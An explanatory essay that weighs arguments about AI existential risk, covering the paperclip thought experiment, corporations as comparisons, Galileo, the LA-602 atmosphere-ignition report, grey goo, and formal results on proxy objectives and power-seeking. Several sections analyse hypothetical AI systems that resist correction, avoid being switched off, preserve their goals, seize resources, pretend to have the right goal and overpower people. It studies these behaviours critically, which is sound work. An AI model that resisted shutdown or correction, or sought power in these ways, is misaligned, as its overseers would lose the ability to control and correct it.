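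Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does now. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone, and conclude that the charge is largely unsupported. They think, for instance, that ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than talk of extinction does. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

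One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the same caution about interests applies here. Some of their evidence is also rather thin. A veto in one state shows that talk of catastrophe doesn't always win, but not that it has no downside. They concede there may be trade-offs, because cleaning bias out of training data might do a lot to reduce present harms and very little to prevent extinction.

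There is better evidence about ordinary readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. This counts against the idea that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. But legislators and funding bodies don't work like survey participants, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation as still open.

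Even solid proof that the scenario distracts from other problems wouldn't show whether it is true, because true warnings can distract too. Critics who say the story gets too much attention are also making an assumption about the size of the danger. Hardly anyone would call a 10 per cent chance of extinction a distraction from biased hiring software. The critics may well be right that the danger is much smaller, but they have to argue for that separately.

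*Expert views about missing AI narratives* gives one reason to be cautious about the story's popularity. An expert interviewed for the paper said that thought experiments about AGI are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. The same is true of stories about greedy corporations.

### Corporations as comparable cases

Unlike Chiang, Stross uses his comparison to ask what the history of companies suggests about future AI. The comparison can do more than illustrate a point, because we have centuries of records about companies, and they pursue goals that may differ from those of the people inside them. Alexander accepts this much too, treating companies and future superintelligences as two types of "non-human optimizers", although he warns against pushing the comparison too far. How far it holds depends on which features companies and AI share.

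| Feature | Corporations | The paperclip machine |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Revenue, the official purpose, and whatever the current boss wants | Paperclips only |
| Knowledge of what people value | The staff have it, but may have little incentive to use it | It could have it and still have no reason to act on it |
| Parts | People, who can object, resign or go to a regulator | Nothing that wants anything else |
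| Speed | Slow, though often faster than the law | Perhaps too fast for anyone to follow |
| Rivals | Many, and some of them can buy it or ruin it | None, if the first superintelligence is as powerful as Bostrom suggests |
| Need for people | Workers and customers | None, once it can run its own factories |

Companies provide fairly good evidence for one part of the AI worry, that a system can contain an accurate understanding of human values and still not act on it. Alexander gives the example of Facebook, which in a sense "knows" that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because the people who make up the company know it, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. The lesson should carry over to machines, because companies have this problem even though being made up of people ought to make it easier to avoid.

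The record on control is mixed. Stross reports that cars kill about one and a quarter million people a year, but he also describes how regulation has made them much safer since the 1930s, when indicators and brakes on all four wheels were optional, through additions such as seat belts and crumple zones. Regulators had decades, and cars crash one at a time, so each mistake was survivable for everybody else. The precedent is encouraging if AI systems fail in small, visible ways, but less so if they change quickly. Stross expects the law to do worse against AIs that evolve too fast for it. He points out that the European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until eight years after the company was founded. The EU's rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people.

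No company has taken over the world, and a sceptic could reasonably count that as evidence against the paperclip story. But the reasons seem to be in the lower rows of the table. Companies have rivals, and they don't last. Stross says the lifespan of a typical firm in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 today. Companies' staff can also turn against them, though a company may try to prevent this. Swoboda and colleagues mention that OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that restrictive agreements prevented employees from reporting safety risks.

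A sceptic can therefore take some comfort from the history of corporations if they expect many competing AI systems that depend on staff and customers. That comfort doesn't extend to a single system that needs nobody, because no corporation has ever been in that position. We can't use this history to determine which expectation is right.

The choice of corporations also affects the answer. One of Alexander's commenters came to think that singling them out takes a lot of motivated reasoning. Alexander's own list of optimisers includes evolution and electoral politics, and one could add armies and governments, some of which have killed far more people than any company. On the other hand, Chiang picked his companies because they behave badly, and most firms behave more like bakeries. Anyone who argues from comparable cases should say why they chose them, and whether they would have accepted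 the same cases as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

In Wiener's bottle factory, the market stops the machine, though late and expensively, which makes the example a useful check on the comparison. A reader with a new scenario can ask what would stop the AI system in the same way, and whether the system needs anything that people could refuse to give it.

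## Decide whether a thought experiment can support a physical claim

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so anyone who wants to know how one would behave has to reason about an imaginary one. Some sceptics don't see how imagining a machine could teach us about real ones. The physicist Pierre Duhem objected to thought experiments in physics on similar grounds. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, he held that they were no substitute for real experiments and wanted science to forbid them. Hardly anyone followed him, since physicists from Galileo to Einstein had found thought experiments too useful to give up. But some thought experiments have misled people badly, so it helps to look closely at one that worked.

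### Galileo's two stones

Aristotle's followers held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. A character in Galileo's dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638) refutes them by argument alone.

1. Suppose that heavier stones fall faster, so that a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at a speed of 4.
2. Tie the two together. The small stone should hold the large one back and the large one should hurry the small one along, so the pair should fall at a speed between 4 and 8.
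3. The pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so by step 1 it should fall faster than 8.
4. The pair can't do both, so the supposition in step 1 is wrong.

*Thought Experiments in Science*, an encyclopedia article, treats this as a standard example of a thought experiment that refutes a theory. Galileo also concluded that large and small stones fall at the same speed, which requires further argument. One way to show it is to imagine tying two identical stones together. Neither holds the other back, so the pair falls at the speed of a single stone although it weighs twice as much. The same is true of three stones or a hundred. If speed depends only on weight, with no sudden jumps between one weight and the next, it must be the same for every weight.

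The argument assumes that two stones tied together count as one body, whose weight is the sum of theirs. It also assumes that a slow body and a fast one joined together move at some speed in between. Both assumptions are hard to deny. The argument further assumes that speed depends only on weight, which is much less secure and is false in air. Large raindrops fall faster than small ones. An Aristotelian could say that speed depends on both weight and shape, and the contradiction would disappear, because two stones side by side don't have the shape of one big stone.

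Electric charge shows how much the positive conclusion depends on that assumption. If an electric field pushes two balls of equal mass, one with twice the charge of the other, the ball with more charge accelerates twice as fast. Someone who thought that acceleration depended only on charge could repeat Galileo's steps. Tied together, the balls have more charge than either alone, so the pair should accelerate fastest, yet the weakly charged ball should hold it back. He would wrongly conclude that all charged balls accelerate alike. Acceleration in a given field depends on charge divided by mass, so if the single balls accelerate at 1 and 2, the pair accelerates at 3 divided by 2, or 1.5, which is between them.

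Falling stones avoid this problem because gravity pulls on every body in proportion to its mass. Experimenters have confirmed this to better than one part in a trillion, and nobody could have established it by imagining stones tied together. Galileo could therefore refute Aristotle's followers with very little physics, but he had to assume this fact about gravity to conclude that everything falls alike.

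### Where the knowledge comes from

*Thought experiments* (Gooding, 1998) describes a long dispute among philosophers about how imagined cases can teach us anything. Rationalists think the mind can grasp laws of nature directly, while empiricists think thought experiments rely on hidden information from experience.

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, takes the empiricist side. He holds that thought experiments are arguments that suppose a hypothetical situation and include details irrelevant to the general conclusion. Galileo could have used cannonballs instead of stones, or glue instead of string. Removing such details leaves something like the numbered steps above, and on Norton's view the thought experiment is exactly as trustworthy as those steps. This helps a critic, who can ask where each premise came from.

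The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes a difficulty for Norton's claim that thought experiments are arguments. Two people may dispute a single thought experiment while each has a different argument in mind. If each argument is a separate thought experiment, they are talking past each other. If one thought experiment can correspond to several arguments, it is unclear how it can be an argument itself. The paperclip story fits this description rather well, since some readers take it as an argument about badly chosen goals and others as an argument about what training does. Norton could perhaps give up the claim that thought experiments are arguments and still insist that a thought experiment deserves trust only if some good argument supports it.

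James Robert Brown is the best-known rationalist in this debate. *Thought Experiments* (Brown and Stuart 2020) summarizes his 1991 book as claiming that some thought experiments, though not all, give us access to the laws of nature without relying on experience. Galileo's is a natural example, because it seems to replace an old theory with a new one without any new data. But a mistake can feel exactly like an insight. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite by imagining someone who throws a spear at its edge. If the spear flies on, that wasn't the edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. This seems compelling, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a space can be finite and still have no edge, as a circle does for anything that moves along it. Brown may be right about Galileo, but his account gives no way to tell in advance whether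 a new case is like Galileo's or like Lucretius's.

Tamar Gendler defended Galileo's story against Norton in 1998 by arguing that no bare argument could have replaced it. She pointed out that an Aristotelian could avoid Galileo's conclusion by saying that two tied stones are still two bodies, or that they become one body only to the degree that they are firmly joined. Hardly anyone gives these replies after picturing the falling stones, because the picture reminds readers of things they know about real objects but have never put into words. She thinks readers are therefore justified in accepting the conclusion, and that they would lose this justification without the imagined case.

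Norton's side can reasonably reply that once somebody puts that knowledge into words, for instance as the claim that the tightness of the string doesn't affect the speed of the fall, it can become another premise in the argument. Nobody can check knowledge that can't be put into words. Gendler may well be right about how Galileo's readers changed their minds, but a reader deciding whether to trust a new scenario needs something to check.

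According to the mental-model account, developed by the cognitive scientist Nancy Nersessian and others, people follow a thought experiment by building a working model of the situation in their heads and watching what it does. The physicist Ernst Mach had a related idea, that thought experiments draw on "instinctive knowledge" stored from past experience. One of his favourite examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is Simon Stevin's loop of chain hanging over a frictionless double slope. Nobody has seen a frictionless slope, but everyone can tell that the loop won't start turning by itself, because then it would turn for ever.

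This account explains why such judgements are often right, and also why they fail. People's experience comes from a limited range of things, so a model that runs smoothly in the head may be badly wrong outside that range. It is easy to imagine a beetle the size of a horse. But if you make a beetle a hundred times longer without changing its shape, its weight grows a million times and the strength of its legs only ten thousand times, so it would collapse. (Galileo makes this point about the bones of giants in the same book as the falling stones.)

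Nobody has any experience of superintelligent machines, so a reader who pictures one will probably draw on what he knows of people and ordinary software. He may find it easy to picture the machine taking over the world, but that is not evidence that it would. The same applies to a sceptic who cannot imagine a brilliant mind caring only about paperclips, since all the brilliant minds he has met were human.

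### What the story is an example of

Scientists use models in much the same way as thought experiments. *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments* (El Skaf and Stuart, 2025) describes recent work on the resemblance, including an argument that a computer model can sometimes replace a thought experiment, although the two don't provide the same grounds for belief. Many models in physics and economics also describe situations that never occur, which raises the question of what we can learn from them about situations that do.

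In *Models*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2010) distinguishes fables, which usually come with their lesson attached, from parables, which need an interpretation from outside. In the biblical parable of the vineyard, for example, the owner pays a penny both to people who worked all day and to people who worked for an hour. Readers who knew only the story could take it to be about divine mercy, or about an employer's right to spend his money as he likes. Cartwright used to think of models as fables, but she came to think they are more like parables, because a model doesn't come with instructions about which general lesson to draw from it. She calls this the problem of which ladder of abstraction to climb, and how far up.

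By her definition, the paperclip story looks like a fable, since Bostrom attached a moral to it, but readers disagree so much about the moral that in practice it works as a parable. The same story could illustrate any of these claims:

- A machine that somebody tells to maximise paperclips will make far too many.
- A machine with a single goal will sacrifice everything else to it.
- Any system that pursues a proxy objective will damage whatever the proxy leaves out.
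- Any agent much more capable than people is dangerous to them.

Each claim covers more cases than the one before, so believing the first isn't enough reason to believe the last, and the story alone doesn't show which claims a reader may accept. Galileo's stones raise the same question. "Heavier stones don't fall faster" is a safe conclusion. The broader claim that everything falls alike in a vacuum is true because of a fact about gravity, and the still broader claim that everything accelerates alike under any force is false.

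Cartwright adds that real experiments have this problem too. Applying a result outside a carefully arranged experiment takes more and stronger assumptions than the experiment itself supplies. So a critic who rejects the paperclip story because it is imaginary, but generalises freely from one laboratory test, is inconsistent.

### Could happen and will happen

A model can show how something could happen without showing that it will, or that it did. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in a 1978 book. He arranged two kinds of coin on a board, each coin standing for a household that moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The households don't mind living in a mixed area, and many would stay even in the minority. But a few moves set off others, and the coins end up in separate districts.

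Schelling showed that a city could become segregated even if nobody in it wanted that. To show that Chicago became segregated this way, someone would still have to find out what people there actually wanted and whether they were free to move. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as landlords and banks that turned black families away.

Moving from "could happen" to "will happen" requires the same sort of evidence for any scenario. For the paperclip story, that means evidence that somebody will build the machine, and that engineers, rival machines or a shortage of electricity won't stop it. A thought experiment can stipulate that none of these obstacles will stop the machine, but in the real world one of them might.

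### What fiction can contribute

Philosophers of science have long distinguished between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, even a dream or a film, as long as somebody then tests it properly. Some philosophers used this distinction to dismiss models. Frigg and Hunter (2010), in *Beyond Mimesis and Convention*, quote Rudolf Carnap, who wrote in 1938 that discovering a model had only aesthetic or teaching value, or at best helped people find ideas. They explain that models became more central from the 1960s onwards, when many philosophers came to see a scientific theory as a collection of models instead of a set of sentences.

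Fiction can help with discovery because a novelist has to work out what happens next and may notice a difficulty that a specialist has missed. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) uses speculative fiction to suggest properties that any general intelligence might need, but doesn't count the fiction as evidence for them. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, keeps a property only if at least two independent fields support it. His tests, which also remove duplicates, cut thirty candidates to twenty-three. The list is open to argument, and he states five predictions along with what result would count against each.

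But novelists choose ideas partly because they make good stories. A machine that rebels on a particular night is easier to write about than thousands of systems that each make a company's decisions slightly worse. Readers who take all their hypotheses from fiction will probably have too many about sudden rebellions.

Fiction can do much less to justify a hypothesis, because the author decides how the story ends. At most it can show that a series of events is coherent, which may be enough to answer somebody who calls it inconceivable. But coherence is weak support for a physical claim, since many coherent stories contain machines that break the laws of physics. A character can also present a good argument, as one of Galileo's does, but the argument would be just as good in a textbook.

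A frightening story can be worth investigating even without evidence that it is true. In an article for the public, Bethe (1946), who had led the theoretical work on the atomic bomb, mentioned a piece of fiction about a chain reaction that destroys the whole earth. He called the concern well taken and said it needed detailed examination. Some of his colleagues had nearly finished such an examination by then.

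### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Edward Teller raised the possibility of a nitrogen fire, Cegłowski's example, at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, well before the first bomb test. Bethe estimated that the chance was very low, but the worry was hard to dismiss because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in August 1946 in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They treated the question as one of income and expenditure. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain comes from fusion. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and give it off as x-rays. Air is transparent to x-rays, so that energy escapes and heats nothing nearby. The physicists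 defined a safety factor for each temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

The fire dies out if this is above 1 and might spread if it is below 1.

To find the gain, they needed to know the number of nuclei in a given volume of air, how fast those nuclei moved, how much energy each fusion released and how large a target each nucleus presented to the others. They knew the first two well enough. For the other two, they followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 million electronvolts, although some reactions release less. They had no measurements of the target's size, so they assumed it was as large as the nucleus itself, and in their most pessimistic version every collision led to fusion.

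Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. They worried because the safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, falling to about 1.6 at a little over 10 million electronvolts, a measure of the particles' average energy that corresponds to more than a hundred billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the air around a real bomb at a few million degrees.

A safety factor of 1.6 doesn't imply a large chance of disaster, because a disaster would have required the nuclei to present a target more than 1.6 times as large as the pessimistic assumption, at a temperature that no bomb could produce in enough air. The hot region would also have had to be big enough for the particles from each fusion to pass on their energy before they escaped, and the physicists considered a sphere 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 million electronvolts would take the complete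 fission of well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if no energy were wasted, whereas the first bomb split about one kilogram.

They also considered much larger bombs. According to the abstract (much of it reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*), even a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres would not ignite the atmosphere. The x-rays would collide with electrons on their way out of such a large mass of hot air and carry off still more energy.

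The three physicists ended their report by allowing for the distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself", and they wanted more work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The report is dated a year after the first bomb test, so it isn't a record of exactly what anyone knew that day. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that he thought the risk had been greater at that test, because their conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts."

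The experiments came later, in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters why. The nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than the report had assumed, so the real safety margin was larger. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, asked what it would take to set off a self-sustaining explosion on earth. They concluded that the atmosphere couldn't sustain one at all, and that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set them off.

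A calculation can still be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when the calculated risk is tiny, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the argument is mistaken. Suppose a paper puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If one such paper in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the chance in those cases is really one in a thousand, then the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. American bomb designers made a mistake of this kind in 1954. They thought one form of lithium in the fuel of the Castle Bravo bomb would contribute almost nothing, and the bomb exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6.

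LA-602 holds up fairly well against this worry because it identifies several obstacles to igniting the air. Even if the physicists had been wrong about how readily nitrogen fuses, the bomb would still have been far too small to heat the air enough.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could copy themselves. He warned that some copies might get loose, and that tough artificial bacteria able to eat almost anything might spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. He called this outcome "gray goo".

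Drexler illustrated the danger of self-copying machines with arithmetic about doubling. If a machine takes a thousand seconds to copy itself, ten hours allows 36 doublings, which makes more than 68 billion machines. He noted that they would outweigh the earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of chemicals long before. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what would happen if nothing ran out. Some ordinary bacteria can double every twenty minutes, nearly as fast, and they haven't outweighed the earth because they run out of food and other organisms eat them.

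In 2000, Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, tried to put limits on the scenario. Machines that take living matter apart and rebuild it must give off heat. He estimated that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around twenty months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to notice. His estimate makes a disaster within days much harder to believe, but unlike the nitrogen calculation, it doesn't show that the process would stop by itself.

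In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which the Institute of Physics announced under the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". Drexler's own summary, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), was more modest. He said the paper's message was that non-replicating systems offer a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things at the molecular scale. The Foresight Institute, which he founded, also claimed less than the Institute of Physics in its press release, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

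He withdrew the idea that this kind of manufacturing requires machines that could replicate out of control. Factories could still multiply quickly by making parts for more factories, as the word "exponential" in the title suggests, but they would stay in place and depend on people for power and materials. If nobody needs to build a free-living replicator to make manufacturing cheap, an accident with one becomes much less likely.

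When the paper came out, he still said that the laws of physics allow such a replicator, although nobody could build one with the tools of the time. He also did not show that one built on purpose would be harmless. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology*, from the group where Phoenix was director of research, accordingly lists grey goo as "now considered unlikely, but still possible".

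The two fears faded for different reasons. The Los Alamos physicists rejected the conditional prediction by showing that even if the bomb went off, the fire wouldn't spread. Phoenix and Drexler mostly didn't dispute the conditional prediction, but lowered the forecast by showing that engineers didn't need to create the starting condition. Their argument is reassuring only as long as nobody has another reason to create it.

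The fear of grey goo faded, but that is less reassuring about AI than it looks. One kind of reassurance would be a calculation like the one about nitrogen, but nobody has one for a superintelligent machine. The other kind would require developers to get what they want without building powerful systems that pursue goals by themselves. In 2026, many companies are building AI agents because customers want software that can carry out long tasks on its own.

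### What to check

A thought experiment gives better support to a claim about the physical world when it has the following features.

- Stated assumptions. A reader should be able to list them and ask where each one came from, including any that seem too obvious to mention. In Galileo's case, the one to look for was that speed depends on weight alone. (The paperclip story needs the same treatment, starting with its premises about the machine's goal and its power.)
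- A known mechanism. Somebody should be able to explain how each step causes the next, using processes that people have observed elsewhere. Physicists had good theories of how electrons radiate before they worried about the atmosphere. An author who relies on a new mechanism needs separate evidence that it exists.
- Quantities that someone can bound. An exact figure isn't necessary, because a deliberately pessimistic one may be enough, as it was for nitrogen. If an author can't say even roughly how fast, how large or how strong something has to be for the disaster to happen, the scenario is probably still a possibility claim.
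- A conclusion that survives a change of particulars. Galileo's refutation works equally well with bricks, and an AI scenario should also survive changes to its incidental details. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because people tend to vary only the details they have already thought of. Cartwright warns that the variations in such checks are usually small, and that it is "dicey" to infer from them that the result will hold in the real case.

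## Restate the paperclip story as an argument

If John Norton is right that a thought experiment is only as trustworthy as the argument inside it, the paperclip story should survive without its paperclips. What remains is roughly this:

1. Somebody can build an AI system that is much more capable than people.
2. The system pursues a goal consistently, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
3. The goal differs from what people value.
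4. Most such goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so the system gains resources and resists correction.
5. When people try to stop the system, it prevails.
6. Therefore people lose control, and with it whatever they value that the goal leaves out.

These premises need different kinds of support. A conceptual claim depends on which ideas are consistent with each other, a mathematical claim needs a proof from stated assumptions, and an empirical claim needs evidence about the world.

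| Premise | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High capability | Empirical | Whether engineers can build such a system |
| 2. Consistent pursuit | Empirical | How trained systems behave over long periods and in unfamiliar conditions |
| 3. A different goal | Conceptual and empirical | The orthogonality thesis makes a bad goal possible, but only facts about training can show how often a system acquires one |
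| 4. Resources and resistance | Mathematical and empirical | A proof can show which actions serve most goals in a simplified world, but not whether a real system takes them |
| 5. The system prevails | Empirical | The system's abilities, people's defences and any rival systems |

Premise 4 is about most goals, so the conclusion is only probable, and only if the system's goal is a typical one.

### What happens when a goal leaves something out

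*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out conditions under which a difference between a system's goal and what people value causes harm. It opens with the story of King Midas, then presents a model in which a person can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about several things, called attributes, and gives the robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them.

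| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| s = (s₁, …, s_L) | The state of the world is a list of L attributes. |
| U(s) rises with each attribute | The person always prefers more of each one. |
| C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with each attribute | Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. |
| The proxy depends on J attributes, with J < L | The robot's objective leaves something out. |
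| sᵢ ≥ bᵢ | Each attribute has a floor. |
| The proxy approaches its highest possible value | The robot keeps going as far as it can. |

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the scores for these four goals. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The scores below are invented to fit these rules, and none can be less than zero.

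| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The robot helps at first because the site began with very little revenue or engagement. Total value peaks at 20, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The last gain of 0.14 in the proxy reduces total value by 1.86.

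Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot settles in one state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. In this example that does only limited damage. Their second theorem, which covers unlimited damage, requires the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u to be compact for every u. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds and some omitted attribute has a low enough floor, the robot will eventually push total value below any level you name.

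Two invented sites show what the condition rules out. Each has only revenue, r, which can't be negative, and well-being, w. Total value is r + w, and the robot maximises r.

- On one site, revenue costs more and more well-being, so that w = 10 − r². If well-being can fall to −90, the robot raises revenue to 10 and total value ends at −80. If well-being can fall to −9,990, revenue reaches 100 and total value ends at −9,890.
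- On the other, each unit of revenue costs exactly one unit of well-being, so that w = 10 − r. Total value stays at 10 however far the robot goes.

So an incomplete goal leads to disaster only if the trade gets worse as it continues and the possible loss is large. Both conditions are plausible for many things people care about, but the theorem assumes them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes as they were, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The person can also keep replacing the proxy as conditions change. This guarantees improvement for a while if the person chooses each proxy well and the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere when the person replaces the proxy. Another remedy is to limit how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*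 (2026) cites their paper among several on that idea. In the four-attribute example, stopping halfway would have given the best possible result. The paperclip machine resists any change to its goal, so its owners can't use these remedies once it is running.

The theorem says less about trained systems, because it assumes a robot that adopts the proxy exactly and pushes it to the limit. It also assumes that the proxy gives some attributes no weight at all. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that machine learning makes this kind of mistake. Someone who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, she argues, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. But image generators that learned from many photographs almost never produce a face without a nose. A system that learned human values from many examples might get them slightly wrong without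 omitting any, so it isn't enough to show that nobody can align AI perfectly. The question is how close is close enough, and nobody knows. (Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the right goal, because its real goal could be almost anything.)

### What most goals have in common

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to prove part of premise 4. It aims to settle a dispute between researchers who expect intelligent machines to seek power and others who think this expectation attributes human instincts to software. Its argument depends on the structure of the machine's environment and doesn't require any instincts.

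The argument can be set in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states in which each action leads to another state, possibly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

For example, suppose that an agent is designed only to maximise its average reward over an unlimited future. It can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned, one to each state, in 24 ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy avoids it, even if nobody has given the agent a fear of death. With a thousand such states, being switched off would have the highest reward in only one assignment in a thousand.

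The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, D and D′. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns D′ into part of D, and that no other relevant outcome shares a state with either set. Turner and colleagues then prove that

P(D) ≥ P(D′) for most reward functions,

where P is the probability that an optimal policy can end in that set. "Most" has a special meaning here. If you take any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards, the arrangements that favour D are at least as numerous as those that favour D′. The reason is that every arrangement favouring the smaller set has a mirror image favouring the larger one. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who is about to meet a ghost can reach only one outcome by dying but thousands by staying alive, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even those that have nothing to do with the game's score.

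They also define power itself, as the average over many reward functions of how well an agent could do from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards, R(s) is its reward for being in s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight it gives later rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

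Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they proved their results only for optimal policies in finite worlds, while learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they outperform people. Counting reward functions also treats every arrangement of rewards as equally likely, although developers try to choose good ones. The researchers conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, would disempower anyone else. The theorem also takes the reward function as given, so it can't show what goals a system has learned.

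### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to the same premise on different grounds. He points out that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. So showing that resources would be useful to a machine doesn't show that it will pursue them, which depends on what it would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

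Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. This assumption is generous to Bostrom, since Gallow suspects that training a machine for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. He gives each way the world could turn out a number for how much Sia would like it. He assumes these numbers have the same average, are as likely to fall a given amount above it as below it, and are independent of one another. If Sia faces a single decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. For example, if she decides only once whether to seize a power station, she is as likely to leave it alone as to seize it.

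He finds three biases all the same.

- Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance. If her possible desires follow a bell curve, the spread in how much she might value an action is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes. This equals 1 for an action with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an action with four equally likely outcomes. The certain action is more often the best available, and also more often the worst.
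- She tends to preserve her current desires, as Bostrom predicted, because she will usually choose better by her own standards if she keeps them.
- She tends to keep choices open. Suppose that she sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She has only a one in ten chance of liking the first prize best, so other things being equal, she will wait nine times in ten.

The third bias follows from almost the same arithmetic as Turner and colleagues' result about being switched off, so Gallow partly confirms their finding. But he denies that this bias amounts to self-preservation. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. The bias towards more choices favours roulette. A preference for predictable actions also doesn't obviously favour gaining new technology or intelligence,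 since the results are hard to predict.

He also criticises Turner and colleagues for modelling a "small world", in which an agent can't care about everything that distinguishes its options. A real Sia who loved calculating the digits of pi might dislike interrupting the calculation to turn people into raw materials. This objection seems to apply to the example with four final states, because the agent there ignores everything that happens on the way to them.

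Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also stresses that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

A reader of an earlier draft pressed Gallow about plans that involve seeking power, and he replied that two of the biases he describes conflict. There are more such plans, because gaining power early leads to more choices, but they are also less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case they were discussing.

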